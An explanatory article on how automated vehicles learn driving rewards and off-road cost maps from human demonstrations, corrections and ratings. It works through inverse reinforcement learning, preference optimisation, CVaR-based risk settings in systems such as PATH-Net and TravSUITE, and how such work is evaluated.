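# Learning driving preferences from human operators: unsafe behaviour, alignment checks and generalisation

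## How human judgements become a driving reward

Learning driving preferences from people means training an automated vehicle on human driving and on human judgements of driving, alongside or in place of rules that engineers write in advance. The training signal comes from operators, who drive, remotely control or supervise the vehicle, and from raters, who score or compare driving without controlling it. Researchers usually turn this input into a reward, which is a number for how good a state, an action or a trajectory is. A trajectory is the vehicle's path over a few seconds, including its timing. Off-road researchers tend to use cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. They store it in a cost map, a grid of the ground around the vehicle in which each cell holds the cost of driving there.

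### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

When a car comes up behind a parked lorry that covers much of the lane on a two-lane road, it can wait, squeeze past, or swing wide over the centre line. A sensible driver would do each of these on some occasion, such as swinging wide if the road is empty or waiting if a bus is coming. A hand-written reward has to rank these options.

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) contains a fairly typical reward function. It has four terms: progress along the lane, speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a penalty for distance from the lane centre divided by lane width, and a final bonus for finishing or penalty for crashing or leaving the road. If the car passes the lorry in a lane 3.5 m wide, moving 1.5 m off centre gives a lane penalty of 0.43 per time step and moving 2 m off centre gives 0.57, each multiplied by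 a weight that the engineer picks. At equal speed and progress, the closer pass scores higher, right up to the point of contact, because no term covers the gap between car and lorry. An engineer can add such a term but must also choose its weight, and a weight that suits one lorry on an open road may leave the car stuck in a street with vehicles parked on both sides.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) describes cars getting stuck this way. Its planners choose among 64 candidate trajectories using a combined score for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. The versions without cameras often chose a stationary trajectory, so the car never set off. Scoring trajectories on progress alone raised the driving score in simulation from 0.5 to 11.6 for one model and from 26.6 to 34.7 for another. The same change did not help the version with cameras, so the problem was probably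 due in part to the camera-less models' poor estimates of the score's components.

Engineers can also rank rules instead of weighting them. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives up the least important rule first, and ranks "do not cross a solid line" above "do not cross a dashed line". Someone still has to choose the ranking. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, collected 19 driving rules and put the number of possible orders above 10^35, so they rank groups of rules. Their default ranking agreed with 80.9% of human choices between pairs of trajectories, which is a good result given that the typical annotator matched the majority only about 84% of the time.

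Written rules capture much of human judgement, and what they miss is mostly context. In one scene, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking favours a lane change to gain clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a car moves into the opposite lane to get round a construction zone and a widely used rule-based score penalises it heavily for leaving its lane.

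### What people can supply

The most familiar signal is the demonstration, a recording of a person driving that serves as an example of wanted behaviour. A recording of an operator steering round a lorry captures the whole manoeuvre, including speed, timing and habits that nobody thought to write down. It doesn't show why the operator chose that manoeuvre or how much worse the alternatives would have been. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe the usual assumption that a demonstration is the best possible behaviour by the person's own internal standard, but drivers who are tired or late may fall short of that standard.

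*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a correction as feedback that refers directly to an observed instance of behaviour, such as an operator steering away when the car drifts towards a lorry. Corrections identify the vehicle's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. They give little information about driving that the operator merely tolerated, and takeover logs often omit the reason for each takeover. An emergency stop gives even less information. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats it as a choice of stopping point along the robot's planned path, so the stop shows where the plan became unacceptable but gives no example of a better one.

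In a comparison, a rater looks at two options and picks one. Researchers like this method because people seem to find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. The choice does not show whether the preferred option was good, since a rater can prefer the less frightening of two bad passes. It also depends on what the rater could see. The 21 participants in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared simplified bird's-eye videos so that they would have the same information as the ranking system under test. A video that draws a lorry as a rectangle cannot show that its driver is about to open the door.

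Raters score each trajectory separately, for instance from 1 to 10, so they can mark both passes as poor. Waymo collects ratings of this kind for rare road situations. Raters may use the scale differently, with one giving a 6 where another gives an 8, and a single number rarely shows which part of the manoeuvre lowered the score.

Finally, researchers can ask people directly. Sun and colleagues asked annotators whether the driving in a clip followed reasonable practice in its context, and had them add a short justification. The answers cover 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15.3% count as failures. *PATH* (2026), a system that recommends routes and speeds to remote operators of off-road vehicles, uses a questionnaire to set how cautious its recommendations should be. Questions can reveal attitudes that a recording would not show, but people may drive less cautiously than they say they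 do. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that preference labels depend on the instructions to raters and on how the scenario is framed.

These signals can be combined fairly easily. Metz and colleagues train the reward model to predict ratings directly and turn most of the other feedback into pairs, in which a corrected trajectory ranks above the original and a demonstration ranks above random behaviour. They tested six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, three of them simple highway tasks. Judgements about general features of a situation mostly worked best. However, a program generated all the feedback from a known reward, so the experiment measures how much information each signal can carry but provides little evidence about how well people give it.

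### Inferring cost from where people drive

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy the action, which researchers call behaviour cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would make the demonstrated driving a good choice. However, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that several different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. If drivers always leave a metre beside a parked lorry, they may be trying not to scrape it, allowing for a door to open, or just following the tyre marks of the car in front.

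Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning handles this by assuming that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and by assuming as little as possible beyond that. Good trajectories come out as likely and clumsy ones as unlikely, so an imperfect driver does not break the method. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) set out the version with a neural network. The network turns sensor data into a reward for each cell of the grid. A planner works out how a vehicle would drive under that reward, and the algorithm counts how often it would visit each cell. Then it compares the counts with the human ones:

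$$\Delta r(s) \propto \mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often people visited cell $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the learner's expected visit frequency. If people crossed a cell in 8 runs out of 10 and the learner would cross it in 3, the difference is +0.5, so the reward there goes up and the cost goes down. If people never crossed a cell beside the lorry and the learner would cross it in 4 runs out of 10, the difference is −0.4 and the cost goes up. The training signal is zero when the two frequencies match in every cell.

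*Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019) applies the same calculation to terrain, and *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to road traffic. The 2020 paper compares human trajectories with a limited set of feasible alternatives because nobody can list every possible trajectory.

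*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) was the first large test of the method. Thirteen people drove a modified golf cart for more than 120 km on the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England, and the researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m. They compared the learned cost map with the hand-written one their vehicles used at the time. When both maps were strict enough to reject every staged collision, the learned map wrongly rejected 20.6% of the paths that people had actually driven, compared with 44.1% for the hand-written map. A tilt error of about one degree in a laser scanner raised those figures to 52.5% and 97.1%.

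The learned cost map was blurred near obstacles. Drivers mostly keep to the middle of a path, and the formula does not adjust the cost of a cell that neither the drivers nor the learner visits. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still lists unstable training, heavy computation and the need for large amounts of data among the method's problems.

### Learning from choices and labels

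For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. If the wide pass scores 2 and the tight pass scores 1, a rater picks the wide pass with probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. Adding ten points to every trajectory's score changes none of the probabilities, so a reward learned purely from comparisons has no natural zero and no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable trajectories. The model also assumes that one scale fits all raters, which is open to doubt.

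Once there is a reward, the developers still have to train a policy, the part of the system that chooses how to drive. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs, each consisting of two options of which a person, or a stand-in for a person, marked one as better. It starts from a policy that already imitates human driving and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the loss for one pair as

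$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy, $y^w$ the preferred trajectory, $y^l$ the rejected one, $\beta$ a strength setting, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is Bradley-Terry again, with the change in a trajectory's log-probability standing in for its score.

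Suppose the frozen policy gives the wide pass a probability of 0.2 and the tight pass 0.4, and a rater prefers the wide one. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 0.3, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.75, and with $\beta$ set to 1 the loss falls to 0.41, even though the new policy is still as likely to choose the tight pass as the wide one. DPO rewards change relative to the frozen policy, so the car's final behaviour depends a lot on that policy.

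Many of the preferences used in current driving systems do not come from people. Among the methods that Yang and colleagues review, DriveDPO builds preference pairs from rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving, and VL-DPO uses a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to choose the preferred option. TakeAD is closer to the original idea of learning from human judgements because it uses human takeovers. Yang and colleagues add that pairs may teach the policy little if they expose no real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety.

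Pairs are also hard to collect on the road, because a car passes each lorry only once. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, introduced in *KTO* (2024) for language models, needs only separate examples labelled good or bad. It raises the probability of good examples relative to the frozen policy and lowers that of bad ones, measuring both against a reference point that tracks the policy's overall drift. If the policy boosts a good example in a way that also increases this drift, the reference point rises too and the policy gains nothing. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends the method where feedback is limited or imbalanced, and *SLIME* (2026) notes that separate weights for the two labels let it handle extreme imbalance. Driving labels are similarly imbalanced. The failure rate in the data of Sun and colleagues is 15.3%, so a bad label would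 need about five and a half times the weight of a good one for the two classes to count equally.

### Dangerous, unlawful, uncomfortable or disliked

A "bad" label can mean at least four things, and the lorry example illustrates each. Passing at speed with a hand's breadth to spare is dangerous even if there is no collision. Crossing a solid line on an empty road with a long view may be unlawful but carry almost no risk. A late, sharp swerve with plenty of room is uncomfortable. Most passengers would hate waiting behind the lorry for five minutes, even though it is safe, legal and smooth.

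Danger and discomfort are the easiest to measure, through quantities like time to collision or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Compliance with the law is harder to measure because traffic rules can be vague or leave terms undefined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no explicit definition of overtaking in either the German road traffic regulations or the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, so it based its definition on court rulings. German law also requires the overtaking car to be "substantially" faster, so a programmer has to decide how much faster that is. Human judgement adds most for dislike, which has no formula.

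The four do not always coincide in real traffic. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A lane rule alone would treat the two much alike. Many human labels blur the same distinctions. Sun and colleagues collected failures that include poor lane keeping, broken traffic rules, lack of progress, discomfort and thin safety margins, but all are labelled "no", so a model trained on that label alone cannot distinguish a slow car from a dangerous one.

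### Measuring agreement

The most common measure of agreement is displacement error, the distance between a predicted trajectory and a reference one, averaged over time. If the plan is 0.2 m off after one second, 0.5 m after two and 1.1 m after three, the error is 0.6 m. This is easy to compute but crude. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can have similar errors while one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. The reference is also just what one driver did on one occasion, and the measure cannot detect faults in that driver's behaviour. It still gives some indication of preference. On 862 pairs of trajectories, with labels that GPT-4 proposed and people checked, Sun and colleagues found that closeness to the recorded human path picked the preferred option 70.5% of the time, against 56.5% for the rule-based score.

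Hausdorff distance compares the shapes of two paths and ignores timing. It is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other, measured in both directions. A car that follows the human line exactly but at twice the speed has a Hausdorff distance of zero but a large displacement error. A single two-metre swerve on an otherwise perfect run gives a distance of about two metres, so many researchers use a modified form that averages the gaps. The learned cost map of Wulfmeier and colleagues scored 0.200 on the modified form, and the hand-written one scored 0.284.

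Both measures usually belong to an open-loop test, which compares planned trajectories with recorded or rated ones without letting the plan change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out its plans, in simulation or in the world, and its actions affect what happens next. Results from the two tests can differ greatly. A small drift towards the lorry adds an error of a few centimetres in an open-loop test, where the next frame puts the car back on the human path. In a closed-loop test, the drift carries over, and the car may soon reach a position that no demonstration covers.

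Some popular tests fall in between. The first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real recordings, has the policy plan once and then rolls the plan forward for a few seconds while the other traffic does not react to it. It also no longer separates methods well, because 18 of the 21 NAVSIM scores that Yang and colleagues tabulate lie between 89 and 92 out of 100. Tests on real vehicles remain scarce and hard to compare.

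Closed-loop results also give some reason for caution about learned planners. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the learned planner of a well-known driving model with textbook planners and left its perception unchanged. The best of them raised the score in a photorealistic closed-loop simulator from 32.0 to 41.8. It also completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which the learned planner had hit a car. The learned planner imitates human driving and was not trained on preferences, so the result does not test preference learning, but it does mean that comparisons should include a hand-written planner. A high closed-loop score also does not prove that a planner drives as people would prefer. Guan and colleagues list human preference in ambiguous scenes among the things that reactive simulation cannot establish.

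### New recordings, new people, new places

A claim that a learned preference generalises can mean three things, depending on what the researchers kept out of training. In the weakest version, they keep out only some of the recordings. Wulfmeier and colleagues set aside a random 5% of their trajectories, which came from the same 13 drivers and city as the rest. Some trajectories in the data set partly overlap, so a test path may share ground with a training path. Their result is good evidence that the method fits those drivers in Milton Keynes, but weak evidence about how it would do anywhere else.

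*PATH* holds out some operators from training to test whether the reward captures something shared or just the habits of the training group. Its aggressive and conservative settings each came closest to the driving of the held-out operator of the matching type. However, the test set had only one such operator per category, so a difference between the two styles can't be distinguished from a difference between two individuals.

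For off-road vehicles, generalising to new places is perhaps the most important kind of generalisation, since the next hillside can have ground that no demonstration covered. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, Karnan (2024) trained a simulated vehicle on two tracks and tested it on others, using Hausdorff distance to the human path. It followed the unfamiliar tracks successfully. He also trained a small wheeled robot to patrol a hallway from video filmed by a person walking the route. The robot still worked when Karnan changed the hallway's appearance. In a dimly lit building with a different floor plan, it completed much of the route before failing.

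## Off-road cost maps learned from expert drivers and remote operators

Off-road ground has no lanes, kerbs or painted lines, so a cost map has to provide much of the guidance that traffic law and road design provide on a street. Part of each cell's cost comes from physics, since a small robot can't climb a boulder whoever is driving it. Much other ground, such as a ditch 15 cm deep or a patch of knee-high grass, may be passable, and the decision to drive through it depends on the vehicle, how rushed the operator is and how cautious they are.

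### Opposite costs for the same pits

In 2019 a team at Peking University tested how much the cost a network assigns to such ground depends on the driving it learns from. *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* describes four experiments with recordings from a vehicle with a laser scanner. The team turned the recordings into 2,388 maps, each 25 m square, which store the height of the tallest thing in every 25 cm cell. One network learned from ordinary driving on flat, straight tracks. The other three learned from 320 scenes with pits in the track. One of these learned from demonstrations of steering round the pits, another from demonstrations of crossing a pit only if it blocked the way, and the third from demonstrations of crossing every pit on the track.

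The network that learned from pit-avoiding driving gave pits a higher cost than flat track, and the two that learned from pit-crossing gave them a lower cost. All of them still gave trees and bushes a high cost. The network that had seen only flat tracks planned routes straight across the pits.

However, only the pit-avoiding trajectories came from real driving. The team made up the pit-crossing ones on real maps, imagining a sturdier vehicle whose driver would cross pits to save time. The result is good evidence that the method follows whatever driving it is given, but it provides no evidence that real drivers disagree about pits.

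In the conditional-crossing experiment, where the driver crossed a pit only when it blocked the way, the learned cost of pits was unexpectedly lower than that of flat track. Such a driver presumably dislikes pits, so their cost should have been higher than that of flat track and lower than that of bushes. The likely reason is that the training formula lowers the cost of any cell that the demonstrations cross more often than the learner does, which makes it hard to distinguish terrain the driver tolerated from terrain the driver preferred.

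The accuracy figures fit this reading. The team compared its planner, which allows for a car's inability to turn on the spot, with the earlier method of Wulfmeier and colleagues, which doesn't. The average Hausdorff distance to the demonstrations was 42% lower than with the earlier method for pit-avoiding driving and 76% lower for driving that crossed every pit. It was only 9% lower for conditional crossing, the one behaviour that calls for some judgement about the scene.

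### Several predictions for each cell

A single cost map also doesn't show where it is unreliable. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, dealt with this by training 16 networks on the same driving. They used about an hour of aggressive driving in an all-terrain vehicle, over terrain including tall grass, bushes and steep gravel slopes, and kept another 15 minutes for testing. At each training step they picked one network at random, planned a path on its cost map to the place the operator had reached 7.5 seconds later, and corrected the costs with the usual inverse reinforcement learning formula. Because the destination was given, the map only had to account for the operator's route to it.

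The 16 networks can settle on quite different costs for the same cell, especially on slopes and in tall grass. A planner needs one number, though, so the researchers had to choose a way to combine them. They used conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance that averages only the worst part of a range of costs. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make the case for it by way of two worse options. A planner that looks at average cost is a poor comfort to passengers, who would not be happy to hear that their car does not crash on average. A planner that looks only at the worst case would never take the car out of the garage. CVaR lies between the two:

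$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_\tau(Z)\,d\tau$$

Here $Z$ is the uncertain cost, $q_\tau(Z)$ is the level that the cost stays at or below with probability $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes to average over. Suppose that out of 100 trips along a track, 90 cost 1, eight cost 10 and two end in a repair that costs 100. The average is 3.7 and the worst case is 100. With $\alpha$ at 10%, CVaR is the average over the ten worst trips, which is 28. If the two repairs cost 20 each, CVaR drops to 12. A rule that at most 10% of trips may cost more than 5 would treat both cases alike. Majumdar and Pavone object to such limits because they ignore how bad the bad outcomes are.

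Majumdar and Pavone meant the formula for the costs of real outcomes, measured in money. Triest and colleagues applied it to the spread between 16 networks' estimates of a cost that has no unit. Suppose eight networks give a patch of tall grass a cost of 0.2 and the other eight give it 0.6. The average is 0.4, and the average of the worst half is 0.6. If all 16 give the trail beside it 0.1, its cost stays at 0.1 at every setting. So the risk setting changes behaviour only where the networks disagree. If all 16 give a hazard the same cost and that cost is too low, even the most cautious setting won't raise it.

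The setting on their vehicle runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the planner uses the average of the 16 costs. At 0.9, it averages roughly the highest tenth, or the costs from one or two of the 16 networks. Negative settings average the lowest costs instead, so at −0.9 the vehicle drives as though the lowest estimates were right.

The researchers tested learned maps at three risk settings on a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh, with waypoints 50 m apart, and compared them with a standard map that gives a high cost to anything tall. A safety driver stepped in if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or had missed a waypoint by more than 4 m. The standard map needed seven interventions, while the learned maps needed four at a risk setting of −0.9, three at 0 and four at 0.9. These counts are too small to show a difference in safety between the three settings. The gap between the learned maps and the standard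 one is more convincing, although a missed waypoint counted the same as a near-collision.

The risk setting changed how the vehicle drove. At 0.9 it went round a patch of grass about 25 cm high that it crossed at other settings, and at −0.9 it cut through taller grass to reach a waypoint. It travelled 1,592 m under its own control at 0.9 and 1,482 m at −0.9, and was slightly slower at 0.9. The effect depended on the networks as well as the formula, because when the researchers replaced the networks with simple weighted sums of terrain features, the cost maps hardly changed with the risk setting.

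Triest and colleagues called choosing the right setting an open problem and listed speed, surroundings and operator preference among the things it should depend on. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, October 2026) adjusts for speed with a rule that makes the vehicle a little more cautious whenever it exceeds one speed and a little less cautious whenever it drops below another. On a snowy 1.4 km course, the vehicle hit obstacles twice without CVaR and not at all with it, though CVaR lowered its average speed from 4.79 to 4.49 m/s. One obstacle was a group of traffic cones, which the training data did not contain. The vehicle planned a path through the cones without CVaR but went round them through the grass with it.

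*TravSUITE* has the clearest test in a new place among these vehicles. The researchers trained on one site, across all four seasons, and kept a second site for testing. The learned map's modified Hausdorff distance to the expert's path was nearly the same on parts of the first site not used for training (1.39) and on the second site (1.40). A hand-designed cost formula with weights tuned on the same driving did worse on the first site (1.46) but equally well on the second (1.40), so at the new site, learning the whole cost function brought no measurable gain over tuning a formula. Both versions relied on a network that fills in parts of the terrain the sensors can't see, and leaving that task out of training hurt the learned map more than any other change.

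### PATH-Net and the operator's own caution

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology and two other institutions presented PATH-Net, a network that addresses operator preference, in *PATH* in October 2026. It advises remote operators, who can't see the vehicle and work from a camera picture and a few readings. They don't feel the tilting and shaking that would warn a driver in the seat. The researchers argue that a route can be optimal by a planner's measure but unacceptable to a cautious operator, who may then stop trusting the recommendations altogether.

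Fifteen people with an average age of 24 used a joystick at a remote station to drive a small vehicle across a hillside near Beijing. They had each practised beforehand, for more than eight hours on average. The hillside had slopes of up to 30 degrees, ditches 10 to 20 cm deep and patches of vegetation, and the drivers could choose between longer routes on gentle slopes and shorter ones over steep ground. Each person drove 15 times, which gave 225 trajectories over a month. The vehicle never exceeded 1.2 m/s, a slow walking pace.

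Nobody labelled any of this driving unsafe, so PATH-Net, like the earlier networks, learns about bad ground only indirectly. The questionnaire supplied the information about attitude.

The questionnaire has five items, each scored from 1 to 5, about how well operators think they control the vehicle and how they weigh speed against safety. The researchers reverse the score of the one safety-minded item and add up all five. Totals of 18 or more count as aggressive, 14 to 17 as neutral and 13 or less as conservative, which gave four aggressive, six neutral and five conservative operators. The total combines confidence with preference for speed, so a confident operator who cares about safety can get the same total as a nervous one in a hurry. The cutoffs also mean that operators with 17 and 18 points get different recommendations, even though operators with 14 and 17 points get the same ones.

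PATH-Net combines laser and camera data for a 10 m square of ground with the last three seconds of the vehicle's speed, turning, roll and pitch. Five output branches then each produce a cost map and a speed map. The branches learn the cost maps through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the speed maps from the speeds at which operators drove. Each branch learns from aggressive, neutral and conservative driving, because the researchers balance its training samples between the three groups. The branches start from different random values and train on different random samples.

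The operator's preference comes in only afterwards, when the system merges the five maps. For each cell it sorts the five costs and averages the $k$ highest, with

$$k = \max\left(1, \lceil (1-\alpha) \cdot 5 \rceil\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for aggressive operators, 0.50 for neutral ones and 0.95 for conservative ones. (A higher $\alpha$ means more caution here but less in Majumdar and Pavone's formula.) The system sets speeds by a similar rule, but picks a single value from the sorted list. If the five costs for a cell are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the three settings give the following results.

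| Setting | Costs that enter the average | Final cost | Speed limit for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 | highest of the five |
| Neutral | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.57 | middle one |
| Conservative | 0.9 | 0.90 | lowest of the five |

These differences can change the route. Suppose a direct route crosses ten cells like this one, and a detour crosses 30 cells that each have a cost of 0.15 in all five maps. The detour has a total cost of 4.5 at every setting. The direct route has a total cost of 4.0 at the aggressive setting, so the planner takes it. Its total cost rises to 5.7 at the neutral setting and 9.0 at the conservative setting, so the planner takes the detour at both.

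As with the 16 networks, the setting has an effect only where the maps differ. If the five costs for a cell were 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, the final cost would rise from 0.40 at the aggressive setting to 0.42 at the conservative one. The aggressive and conservative operators may well disagree about that cell, but their disagreement does not directly affect the final map. This amounts to assuming that cautious people avoid ground where the system's branches differ, which is plausible for confusing terrain but less so for a steep slope that everyone can see clearly.

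The parameter $\alpha$ also gives coarser control than it appears to. With five maps, $k$ can only be a whole number from 1 to 5, so any value of $\alpha$ from 0.8 upwards gives the same result. Because the system sorts costs and speeds separately, a cell's final cost can come from one branch and its speed from another.

The "aggressive" setting is the plain average that Triest and colleagues used as their neutral setting, so it takes no risks in the sense used for the 2023 vehicle. It is aggressive mostly because of the speed rule and by comparison with the other two settings.

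### How well the recommendations matched

The researchers trained on nine operators and used three others, one from each group, to check progress during training. They kept the last three, again one from each group, for the final open-loop test. They report how far the paths of the aggressive and the conservative test operator lay from the recommendations, using the modified Hausdorff distance.

| Source of the recommendation | Distance to the aggressive operator's paths | Distance to the conservative operator's paths |
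|---|---|---|
| PATH-Net, aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m |
| PATH-Net, neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m |
| PATH-Net, conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m |
| Velociraptor | 0.37 m | 0.36 m |
| HDIF | 0.39 m | 0.38 m |

The last two rows are earlier systems that do not account for who is driving. *Velociraptor* (Triest, Sivaprakasam and colleagues, 2024) learned cost and speed maps from about 40 minutes of expert driving. HDIF, from *How Does It Feel?* (Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues, 2022), predicts cost from the way the ground shakes the vehicle. On its original vehicles, HDIF cut interventions by up to 57% compared with a map of obstacles alone. It was not designed to match operators' routes, so its last place here is not very surprising. The Beijing team retrained both systems on its own data and ran all the cost maps through the same planner.

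A matched setting comes within two grid cells of the operator's path. Speed error was also lowest at the matched setting, averaging about 0.1 m/s, compared with 0.35 m/s or more at the opposite setting. But a mismatched setting does worse than both systems that ignore preferences. For the aggressive operator, the matched setting is 0.14 m better than the neutral one, and the opposite setting is 0.30 m worse. If the questionnaire's only mistake were to swap the two extremes, it would have to be right more than about two thirds of the time to beat giving everyone the neutral setting. Real mistakes would more often put someone in the neighbouring group, which would increase the error less.

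Nobody knows how often the questionnaire is right, because the test had only one operator of each type. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the ranges around the averages, such as 0.17 ± 0.04 m, describe how much one person's driving varied from trial to trial. A test with, say, ten new operators of each type would show how many drive the way their answers suggest. The comparison gives no figures for neutral operators, the largest group.

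The close match with the aggressive operator is also a little puzzling. The aggressive cost map averages branches that all learned from a balanced mix of operators, so one would expect it to resemble a typical operator more than an aggressive one. Perhaps the higher speed limits let the planner take straighter lines, but the researchers did not test the cost rule and the speed rule separately, so the experiments don't settle this.

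PATH-Net was tested with operators it had not been trained on, but all the driving took place on the same hillside, so the results don't measure how it would perform on another slope. *TravSUITE* tests at a new site but does not try to distinguish one driver's preferences from another's.

### Clearance, speed and workload

On the test recordings, the aggressive setting gave a minimum clearance of 0.18 m and an average recommended speed of 1.07 m/s. The neutral setting gave 0.35 m and 0.68 m/s, and the conservative setting gave 0.62 m and 0.43 m/s. At the recommended speeds, covering 10 m would take about 23 seconds on the conservative setting and about nine on the aggressive one.

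The order of the speeds follows from the design, since the conservative speed limit in a cell can never be higher than the aggressive one. The clearances are more informative, because the cost rule doesn't include distance to obstacles. Conservative trajectories also had a lower average cost (0.14, against 0.36 for aggressive ones), even though the researchers measured it on the map that the aggressive planner uses, the plain average of the five maps. This is probably because the planner weighs terrain cost against distance to the goal, and the conservative setting raises only the terrain cost, which favours detours.

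A clearance of 0.18 m may be reasonable beside a bush but bad beside a drop, especially if the picture reaches the operator late. The study reports no counts of collisions, rollovers or times the vehicle got stuck, with or without the recommendations, so we can't tell whether the aggressive setting respects a preference or helps an overconfident operator take dangerous risks. The researchers describe the speed map as advice, not a safety limit.

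They also asked operators about workload using the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales from 0 to 100. The average score was 34.7 without recommendations and 22.2 with them. Frustration fell most, from 31.0 to 11.6, and mental demand fell from 42.3 to 31.3. Operators' worries about how well they would perform fell least, from 30.1 to 25.1.

These ratings describe the workload that participants expected. Participants first rated remote driving without extra information, then rated the same kind of task after looking at PATH-Net's routes and speeds. Because everyone followed that order, some of the drop may come from growing familiarity with the task or the questionnaire. Some may also come from a wish to be kind about a system that its developers had just shown them. The researchers accept that the comparison can't establish a cause. Starting half the participants with the recommendations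 would have controlled for the order with little extra effort.

### Driven routes as a benchmark

PATH-Net covers a 10 m square of ground, and the maps on the all-terrain vehicles reach 40 or 50 m ahead. Deciding which side of a lake to take, for example, needs a much larger map. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues trained a network to produce such maps from satellite images, aerial laser scans and OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain (*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, July 2026). The human data consisted of 1,130 km of GPS traces that people had uploaded to OpenStreetMap. The researchers used speed to filter out walks and stationary stretches, and compared the traces with satellite images. About two thirds of the distance lay more than 5 m from any mapped road or trail.

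Inverse reinforcement learning does not suit these traces because it needs a model of the driver's vehicle and options, and nobody knows what vehicles made the traces or what their drivers wanted. Viswanath and colleagues instead treat each driven cell as an example of passable ground and every other cell as unknown. An ordinary classifier would treat undriven cells as bad ground, so it would class a meadow beside a track as impassable because nobody happened to cross it. Viswanath and colleagues correct for this by estimating what share of all cells belongs to driven corridors and subtracting the error that such cells would contribute to the "bad" class.

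This protects the meadow, but it gives the network very little information about where not to go. The researchers looked at 73 cases in which two routes joined the same points, one with many traces and the other nearly unused. A network that learned from the traces alone gave the two routes almost the same score, differing by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding rules for slope, abrupt height changes and ground reflectivity raised the difference to 0.124, and adding mapped roads and past traces as further hints raised it to 0.200. Much of how the finished map scores terrain therefore comes from engineers' rules, such as one that sharply lowers the score of slopes around 30 degrees.

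The main benchmark uses 356 driven routes, on average 412 m long, from 20 scenes held out of training. For each route, a planner proposes four paths between the same end points, and the benchmark scores only the one closest to the driven route, using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, both moving forward at any pace, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Unlike the Hausdorff distance, it takes into account the order in which the paths visit places.

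The learned map scored 61.3 m, compared with 68.4 m for a hand-designed map and 108.4 m for a map of height alone. Another system, OVerSeeC, scored 77.5 m using written preferences: roads and trails first, then grassland and open areas, with quarries, water and dense vegetation off limits. The learned map beat the hand-designed one by about 10% in scenes it was not trained on, even though the researchers had tuned the hand-designed map's weights separately for each site. Still, a score of 61 m on a 412 m route allows quite different paths, even after the planner has had four attempts.

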